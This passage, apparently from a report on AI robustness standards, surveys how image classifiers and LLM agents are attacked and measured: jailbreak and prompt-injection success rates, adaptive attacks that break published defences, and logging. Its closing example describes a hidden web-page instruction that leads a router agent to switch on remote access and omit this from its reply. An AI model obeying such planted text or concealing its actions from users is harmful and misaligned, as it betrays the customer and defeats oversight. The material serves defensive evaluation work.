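- a larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful;
- the attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.

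An assessor could run these checks without inventing a new attack, which makes them unusually well suited to a standard. They can reveal that an evaluation is flawed, but passing them does not prove that it is sound. An attacker needs only one successful attack, so a defender has to show that none exists.

### Randomised smoothing

A proof of robustness avoids this contest. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to get one for a classifier f of any size, by using f to build a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value, classifies every noisy copy with f, and returns the most frequent answer.

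Let p_A be the probability that f puts a noisy copy of the image in the most frequent class, A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up, B. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probabilities can't change much. The question is how much they could change for the least favourable f that fits the known values of p_A and p_B. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case for A is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with everything outside A on the side towards which the attacker moves. In that case the probability of A falls to

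Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. By the same reasoning, the probability of B can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A is sure to stay ahead as long as the first value is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, this means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius, below which no change in the ℓ2 norm can alter the answer:

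R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. At this distance, both classes have a probability of 50% in the worst case. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could take one value from black to white or move a thousand values by 8/255 each.

The formula gives the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. In practice, the two probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds on one graphics card for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Fewer copies give smaller radii. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, 100 copies can certify a radius of no more than about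 1.5σ at this level of confidence, and certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000.

| Certified radius (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy of the same smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy on ordinary images falls. An assessor would also have to check which classifier the company uses in its product, because the certificate covers only g. A company that certifies g but runs f because it's faster has no guarantee. Using 100 noisy copies cut the time to 0.15 seconds per image, but the procedure then returned no answer for 12% of ordinary images, and an attacker could make this happen far more often.

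### Formal verification

Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic, so its guarantee does not rely on sampling. The simplest technique passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an input x can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two neurons both copy x, and the correct class leads by a margin of 0.15 plus the first neuron minus the second. The neurons always cancel, so the margin is always 0.15 and the answer never changes. But a verifier that tracks each neuron's range separately ignores the fact that the two are always equal. It must allow for the first being 0.4 while the second is 0.6, which gives a margin of −0.05, so it cannot certify the input.

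If the verifier splits the range at 0.5 and checks each half, the lowest possible margin is 0.05 in both, and the proof succeeds. The best current tools combine tighter bounds with this kind of splitting, called branch and bound. Every split turns one problem into two, so verifying a large network can exceed any time limit.

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026 there were 11 teams and 24 sets. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

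This 94% success rate is weak evidence about commercial systems, because people choose competition problems that the tools have some chance of solving. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. Those who contributed the vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, reduced them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They also replaced a component that is hard to verify and set the limit at 1/255. In the benchmark for text, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the classifier that reads the list, which has about 4,000 parameters.

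Training a network so that software can verify it also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six state-of-the-art networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best had a certified accuracy of 35.49% and an accuracy of 57.19% on clean images, while the leader on RobustBench had 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. A buyer who insists on proof would have to accept a model that misclassifies more than four in ten clean images. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, verification was inconclusive in 2,994 of 60,000 cases.

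A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They recorded none from second-placed Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The true answer is usually unknown, so the organisers can normally detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some problem sets now contain hidden counterexamples to catch such errors, and in the longer term the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

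Rounding is also a problem. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network rounds, and the classification of an input very close to the boundary between two classes can change with the software version. The 2026 competition therefore used a fixed software setup to check counterexamples. An assessor would have to do the same, and even then the result for a borderline input might not hold on the customer's hardware.

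### Why one figure does not transfer

Two simple models show how much a classifier's measured robustness depends on the threat model. Both classify images of 100 pixels as bright or dark, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Model A uses only the central pixel and classifies an image as bright if that pixel is above 0.5. Model B classifies it as bright if the average of all 100 pixels is above 0.5. Half of the test images are bright. In every bright image, the central pixel is 0.7 and the average is 0.6. In every dark one, they are 0.3 and 0.4.

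| Permitted change | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.15 (ℓ∞) | 100% | 0% |
| Total length up to 0.5 (ℓ2) | 0% | 100% |
| Any one pixel goes black | 50% | 100% |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the central pixel of a bright image falls no lower than 0.55, so A is safe. But the attacker can darken all the pixels together and bring the average down to 0.45, which fools B. Under the ℓ2 limit, the attacker can change only the central pixel and lower it from 0.7 to 0.2, which fools A. If the attacker instead darkens all 100 pixels equally, the average falls by only 0.05, too little to fool B. A buyer's choice of model would therefore depend on which row of the table they saw.

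The norms differ as much for real images. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by half the brightness scale stays within that ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Training against one norm doesn't provide much protection under another, as Athalye and colleagues noted of adversarial training with ℓ∞.

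Neither norm describes how images usually change when a camera is in use. Tilting a camera slightly changes many pixels by a large amount, although people still see the same object. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers camera movements, but the examples it gives are a shift of 0.01 mm and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. In another set, a second neural network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the proof must cover all of them. This comes closer to realistic changes, but the guarantee is only as good as the network's ability to reproduce real slants. RobustBench ranks classifiers separately on common corruptions, such as noise and blur.

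Changing the dataset can matter more than changing the defence. One method keeps 70.69% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, lists the same method and network design at 42.66%. Part of the fall comes from the harder task, but even among images the model classifies correctly without an attack, about 76% are still classified correctly under attack on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy can also drop without an attack. A traffic-sign classifier from the competition was right on 96.45% of German signs, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, although its developers tested it only on types of sign that also occur in Germany.

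*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2021 critique, argues that the standard limit of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise the altered images almost every time, and that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases. The point about resolution is a good reason not to apply results from tiny pictures to medical scans or road scenes. The point about detectors is less convincing, since an attacker who knows about a detector can design the attack to evade it. One of the methods that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 was meant to detect adversarial examples, and it kept only 5% accuracy.

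Ranking models by robust accuracy also hides their loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. One RobustBench entry that combines several networks has 95.23% ordinary and 68.06% robust accuracy, against 93.68% and 73.71% for the leader. The combined model makes fewer mistakes overall if attackers tamper with fewer than about 22% of the inputs. A spam filter may face attacks above that rate, but most cameras won't. Even below it, the leader could be the better choice if a mistake caused by an attacker does more damage than an accidental one.

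### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards on this subject are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1, published in 2021, is the technical report that Bezombes and colleagues mentioned. It gives an overview of existing methods, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023. As a technical report, it can't set a binding threshold.

Part 2, on formal methods, has been a full international standard since August 2023. It covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties (ISO/IEC, 2023). This scope does not seem to include rules on how robust a system has to be.

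Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) drew up the text in December 2025 as a Draft International Standard, a late stage at which national bodies can still comment and vote. The British standards body issued it for comment in February 2026, as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)*. The draft requires organisations to document the system's intended conditions of use and the disturbances it should withstand. They must test each disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations, and repeat the assessment with fresh data once the system is in use.

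The draft requires thresholds but gives no numerical values. The organisation must set its own threshold before the assessment and justify it by the task, the context and accepted good practice. Depending on the method, the threshold may limit the drop in performance, the share of failed tests or the estimated probability of a failure. If the result is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust along that property". For two other methods, the draft recommends using the results only to compare models. Leaving the number open is easy to defend, since the right acceptance criterion depends on the product.

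The treatment of attacks is much weaker. The draft devotes two sentences to measuring adversarial robustness. It suggests computing the rate of misclassification under a fixed maximum change to the input, using FGSM, PGD and, oddly, techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. These sentences don't mention the choice of norm, the number of steps, or adaptive attacks. Since any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a developer could run the single-step FGSM, report a small drop in performance and declare the system robust, even if PGD would have fooled it on every image. The draft calls for good practice in setting the threshold but not in choosing the attack, so an assessor who objected might find no support in it.

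Some of the other methods in the draft measure random failure rather than resistance to an attacker. If one random change in a million fools a model, the model passes a threshold of one in 100,000, but an attacker would search for that change. The draft also suggests that a model with confident predictions is likely to be more robust, but networks often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. These methods can help predict how a system copes with bad weather or a worn sensor. To measure resistance to attacks, the committee could adopt most of what it needs from RobustBench: a stated norm and ε, AutoAttack as a minimum, and an adaptive attack on any defence that might interfere with the gradient.

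## Measuring the robustness of language models and agents

Robust accuracy works for an image classifier because an assessor can measure how far an attacker has changed an image, and because each image has one correct label. Neither is true of a language model. Suppose the home-networking company turns its model into an agent by giving it tools to read web pages and change the settings on a customer's router. A customer complains of a slow connection, and the agent looks up a support page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to switch on remote access.

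There is no natural way to measure how much this page differs from a clean one. Adding "not" to a sentence changes only three letters but reverses its meaning, and a whole page can be rewritten without changing what it means. An assessor could limit the number of changed words, but attackers would have no reason to stay within that limit, since the customer never sees a clean copy. The agent also has no single correct output. It could speed up the connection in several ways, and it might also switch on remote access while doing so.

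Most language models pick their words partly at random, so a malicious web page might fool an agent on only one visit in fifty. One success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Evaluators therefore attack the system and count how often they succeed, rather than trying to prove that no attack exists within some limit.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of attacked targets on which an attack succeeds, and the two can differ enormously. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 language models by indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker controls something the agent reads, such as an e-mail or a file,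 while the user's own request is innocent. An attack generally counted as successful if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 harmful behaviours achieved at least once | 35.1% | 100% |
| Share of 2,679 replayed attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

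Each replayed attack had already worked against at least one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable per attempt as Claude Opus 4.5, but it allowed only about three times as many of the harmful behaviours. Attacks on Opus succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but contestants still got it to carry out 13 of the 37 behaviours they sought.

Evaluators also differ in what they count as an attempt. Gray Swan let participants see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest with 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 successes, or 3.4% of attempts. The paper reports an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because that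 rate is calculated per user session, in which a participant could send several messages.

Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. That is fair with respect to information but not effort, because the contest lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes, and a criminal group could spend more time and money.

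A developer can test the model alone or the finished product with its filters. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the additional classifiers that protect the model in production. OpenAI says these classifiers make jailbreaks much harder, but a buyer can't tell from the tests how much harder.

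### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 1% and N = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same arithmetic limits what a company can conclude from a test in which no attack succeeds. Suppose the home-networking company attacks its agent 300 times and fails every time. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, there would still be a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance that all 300 failed. At 95% confidence, the company can therefore rule out only success rates above about 1%, and an attacker with 100 attempts might still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. As a rule of thumb, N failures in N attempts rule out rates above 3/N, so the company would need about 30,000 failed attempts to lower the limit to 0.01%. That limit would apply only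 to attacks like the ones in the test.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent with the same chance of success. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes trying to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The attacks evidently succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in others, and repetition helps an attacker only in the scenarios in between.

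The average success rate per attempt is not enough to predict how many forbidden requests will succeed after repeated attempts. In a hypothetical case where half of the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half never work, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker will have succeeded with 43% of them, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance. No number of attempts will bring the figure above 50%.

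Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, looked for the shape of this curve by sending models many variations of each forbidden request. They counted a request as broken if at least one of the first N variations worked, and found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. Suppose b is 0.5 and attackers have broken 37% of the requests after 10 attempts. The power law then predicts 73% after 100 attempts and 90% after 1,000. If every request had the same chance and the attempts were independent, the figure would already be 99% after 100. Hughes and colleagues used their formula to forecast results from a tenth of the samples, which would make testing much cheaper.

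*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. Averaging over requests that differ in difficulty can be enough to produce such a curve. Other researchers had reported that success grows faster than the power law at large N, but the paper attributes this to the limited size of the datasets. Any finite set contains a hardest request, and the curve depends increasingly on that request as N grows. A standard should therefore call for the success rate at the number of attempts the tester actually made, and treat any figure beyond it as a forecast.

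The attempts also have to differ from each other. If a tester sends the same text a hundred times to a model that always gives the same answer, they have made only one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in the paper's main experiments, so nearly every attempt produced a new response.

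The paper also uses an exact formula that helps when two evaluators have made different numbers of attempts. If k of M recorded attempts succeeded, a random selection of n of them contains at least one success with probability

1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 attempts, the probability for a selection of 10 is 19%, and the first success comes on average at about the 34th attempt. Both evaluators can use this to state their results for the same n.

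Human attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not random draws. In the contest analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but for several models they rose faster for a while, perhaps because someone had found an effective strategy and reused it. A tester who stopped just before such a discovery would have underestimated the risk.

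### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers working on image classifiers learned from the defences broken in 2018 that testing with old attacks proves little. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that work on language models had repeated the mistake of relying on such tests. They tested 12 published defences using adaptive attacks and ample computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

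| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and compares its actions | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

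The rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and 2% for MetaSecAlign under the fixed attacks of a public benchmark. For MELON, the rate was 19 percentage points higher when the attacker knew about the defence, which shows how much a threat model can change a result.

Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand. They also held a contest in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 and defeated all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the participants collectively succeeded in 100% of scenarios and an automated search in 69%. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but the result still poses a problem for standards. For images, a committee can name AutoAttack as a minimum test because simple algorithms find adversarial examples better than people do. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable,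 so naming one would set a rather weak minimum.

The study used different benchmarks for different defences, so the 71% for PIGuard doesn't prove that PIGuard is better than the others. Nasr and colleagues also set out to test whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defence that fails against a well-funded expert may still stop an opportunist who copies an attack from the internet.

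CAISI got a similar result with a commercial model. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich in which agents do everyday tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had done well against AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a random subset of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks, then tested them on the rest. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Holding back some tasks showed that the attacks hadn't merely been fitted to particular ones, and a conformity test could take the same precaution.

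CAISI also warned against relying on averages across tasks. The five tasks behind the 57% figure ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The file theft rarely worked, but downloading and running a malicious program often did, which could give an attacker control of the computer. If a standard set a pass mark only for the average, a developer could offset a dangerous weakness with good results on harmless tasks.

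### Public contests

Contests give evaluators attacks that a small team would probably not think of. Zou and colleagues describe a contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios during March and April 2025. Participants succeeded against every model on every target behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the attacker is the user.

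The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. These figures assume an attacker who already has a library of working attacks, which is realistic for criminals who share their methods. They give little indication of how long it would take someone to find a new attack.

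The difficulty of such a library depends on which models its attacks come from. When Gray Swan replayed the attacks from the later contest, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Gray Swan published only 95 of its attacks, presumably to prevent misuse, and chose ones that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. The developer of one of those closed models would therefore learn almost nothing from a near-zero success rate on the public set.

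Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that call software tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. This precision is misleading because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Of the five families of near-identical attacks that worked across models and scenarios, four each came from a single person. If a few different people had taken part in the contest, the success rate might have been well outside this interval.

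The contests are better at comparing models than at estimating the risk from any one of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the models differed sharply and that the differences didn't simply follow capability, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Success rates for prompt injection have been declining, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In Gray Swan's replays, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement may be because Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the contest, so none of the attacks were designed for it.

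### Errors by automated judges

Evaluators usually have another language model decide which attacks worked, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of responses. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can be fooled like any other model. The danger is greatest when an automated attack uses the judge's score to improve itself, because it may learn to raise the score without getting any real help from the target model.

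Even random errors distort the results. If t is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is

measured rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose that attacks actually succeed 1% of the time on model A and 3% on model B, and that the judge recognises 90% of real successes. Model A tends to answer forbidden requests with long, harmless generalities, and the judge mistakes 4% of these for real help. Model B refuses in one line, so the judge mistakes only 0.5% of its refusals for real help. The measured success rates are 4.9% for A and 3.2% for B, so A appears less robust even though it is safer.

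Repeated attempts greatly increase the effect of false positives on the measured failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, independently, a model that never gives forbidden help will appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that a judge with fewer false positives would give more accurate results when the number of attempts is large.

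Checking every reported success by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, removes false positives but doesn't find successes that the judge missed. Finding those requires someone to read a sample of the reported failures too. In the 2025 contest, automated judges made the first decision and experts at AISI could hear appeals. Participants presumably appealed only when a decision had cost them a prize, so the appeals would have corrected missed successes but few false positives. AISI has since published a statistical framework for estimating a judge's reliability as part of the evaluation.

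For agents, a program can check whether the agent made a particular tool call, which leaves less room for error. Gray Swan did this in most scenarios and used a language model only to score how well the agent's reply concealed the attack. It set the pass mark based on experience in earlier contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and about 53% of those also met the other criteria, so its overall rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions met them. If Gray Swan had counted every harmful action, Opus would have had a rate of about 2% and Gemini about 16%, a gap of about eightfold instead of 17-fold. Neither definition is wrong, but an attack that steals a company's files does harm even if the company discovers it a day later.

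### Common benchmarks and developers' own figures

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released a first version of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The benchmark scores the safety of a model's answers with and without jailbreaks and reports the difference as the "resilience gap". This separates the effect of the attacks from the model's ordinary behaviour. But a model that often gives unsafe answers without a jailbreak can have a small gap because its score has little room to drop, so buyers would need to see both scores as well as the gap.

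AgentDojo has become a common benchmark for agents, but it exists in more than one version. CAISI corrected bugs in the original scenarios, added new malicious tasks, and released the result as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Two companies that cite AgentDojo may therefore have run different tests. Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark every quarter because fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date. Updates keep a test difficult but make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's unless someone reruns the old model on the new attacks.

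In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. It is voluntary and doesn't set a pass mark, but it could at least lead developers to disclose the settings that others need to interpret a score.

For now, developers mostly publish figures from their own tests. OpenAI's system card puts Astra's per-query resistance to indirect prompt injection at 99.79%, up from 96.23%, so its attack success rate was 0.21%. The nearest figure for a rival in the contest data is 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

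| | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | Gray Swan, an outside company |
| Attackers | An automated system | People competing for prizes |
| Unit | Each query to the model | Each participant's attempt |
| Success | Attack redirects the agent beyond the user's request | Harmful action, usually also concealed from the user |

These figures don't support any ranking, or the conclusion that Astra is more than twice as robust, because the attackers, the scenarios and the definition of success all differ. OpenAI also had Astra tested with Gray Swan, which is a better basis for comparison if the other developer's model faces the same attacks under the same settings.

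Even OpenAI's own figures are hard to compare over time. The company warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, and it has retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly solved them. It built its fixed set of jailbreaks by attacking earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress at OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can tell how a competitor's model would have scored.

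An attack success rate per query also understates the risk over a long period. At 0.21% per query, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. OpenAI uses a stricter measure for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and the system card plots the pass rate against n. If developers published such curves for a shared set of attacks, customers could choose the number of attempts that fits their own situation.

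### Measuring effort instead

When every model eventually fails, the time it takes to break one may be more informative than the failure rate. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI had found one for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the older system, while the newer one required a new jailbreak that took experts over seven hours to develop.

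A success rate would not have shown this difference, because the two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found. Measuring the time needed to find a jailbreak also shows where safeguards are weak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said his team might need 30 minutes to jailbreak one provider's latest model and five hours to jailbreak another's. Developers concentrate their defences on certain subjects, so the same model can be hard to break on biology but easy to break on another subject. AISI found very little relation between a model's general capability and its robustness, and thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

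Hours of expert time are a rough measure, however. Each result comes from one team testing one system, and another team might have been lucky in the first hour or stuck for a week. The same experts can't repeat the test because they already know an attack that works. The time needed also depends on what others have published, so an unchanged system can become easier to break. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers have such a tool, computing costs may matter more than expert hours.

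The developer may also change the system after the test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the product customers received. The figure also can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, because the requests and defences differed.

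Safe manufacturers have long used effort as an acceptance criterion. A safe with the American TL-30 rating has to withstand 30 minutes of attack with specified tools. But a burglar has to spend those minutes on every safe, while someone who has found a universal jailbreak can give it to thousands of others, who need no skill to use it. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle to a lone amateur but a minor one to an organised group. How much protection it gives depends largely on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak.

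A standard could combine effort with success rates. It might require a team with stated qualifications and full knowledge of the defences to attack the complete product for 40 hours, and set a maximum share of harmful tasks the team may accomplish, with a stricter limit for the most dangerous ones. Two laboratories with different experts could still reach different verdicts, so the standard would also have to specify how many teams must try and whose result counts. Taking the worst result would be the cautious choice, since real attackers will use the best method anyone has found.

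## What a running system has to record

Testers have eventually broken almost every agent they attacked seriously, so a company that runs one should expect to investigate a successful attack. Suppose the home-networking company's agent follows the hidden instruction on the support page and switches on remote access to a customer's router. Three weeks later the customer finds a stranger on the network and complains. By then the attacker has removed the instruction from the page, so the company's log may be the only evidence left.

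### What an investigator needs

A traditional web server's log lists who requested what and when. That is often enough, because engineers can read the program's code to find out why it responded as it did. An agent's behaviour also depends on text it reads while it is running, so the log has to preserve that text. A shortened record of the incident might look like this:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e...",
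  "user": "customer-20881",
  "agent": {"id": "router-agent", "version": "3.4"},
  "model": {"name": "router-helper", "version": "2.1", "hash": "9f2c..."},
  "settings": {"temperature": 0.7, "seed": 4417},
  "system_prompt": {"version": 12, "hash": "b80a..."},
  "steps": [
    {"time": "10:02:11.204", "type": "input",
     "content": "My connection is slow."},
    {"time": "10:02:13.870", "type": "tool_call", "tool": "read_page",
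     "arguments": {"page": "speed-guide"},
     "result": {"hash": "e5d3...", "stored_copy": "pages/e5d3"}},
    {"time": "10:02:17.015", "type": "tool_call", "tool": "change_setting",
     "arguments": {"wifi_channel": 11}, "result": "ok"},
    {"time": "10:02:17.940", "type": "tool_call", "tool": "change_setting",
     "arguments": {"remote_access": "on"}, "approved_by": null, "result": "ok"},
    {"time": "10:02:20.306", "type": "output",
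     "content": "I moved your Wi-Fi to a less crowded channel."}
  ]
}
```

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. A full record would also include the date and time zone.

An investigator who opens the stored copy of the page finds a line of white text on a white background telling AI assistants to turn on remote access. The agent did so four seconds after reading the line, although the customer had not asked it to, and its reply mentioned only the Wi-Fi channel.

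Without the stored copy of the help page, the company could not see what caused the agent's behavior. The log would show only that the agent read the page and changed two settings, and anyone who visits the page today will find it harmless. The company might blame the model and spend weeks retraining it while the attacker hides the same instruction on other pages.

| Missing field | What the investigator can't establish |
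|---|---|
| Model version and hash | Which other customers were using the same model |
| Text of system prompt 12 | Whether the company's own instructions told the agent to enable remote access |
| User's input | Whether the customer asked for it |
| Tool arguments | Which setting the agent changed |
| Agent's identity | Whether the agent or the customer made the change, if both use the customer's account |
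| Output | Whether the agent told the customer |
| Time and order | Whether the agent read the page before or after changing the setting |

### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explainer from the German association of electrical engineers, these logs should help people detect risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after its release, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) oversee its operation. For most systems, Article 12 leaves the provider to decide which fields would serve these purposes.

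The Act sets minimum logging contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out wanted people in camera footage. Logs for these systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A list is easier to write for these systems because they all do much the same thing. The Act has no equivalent list for agents.

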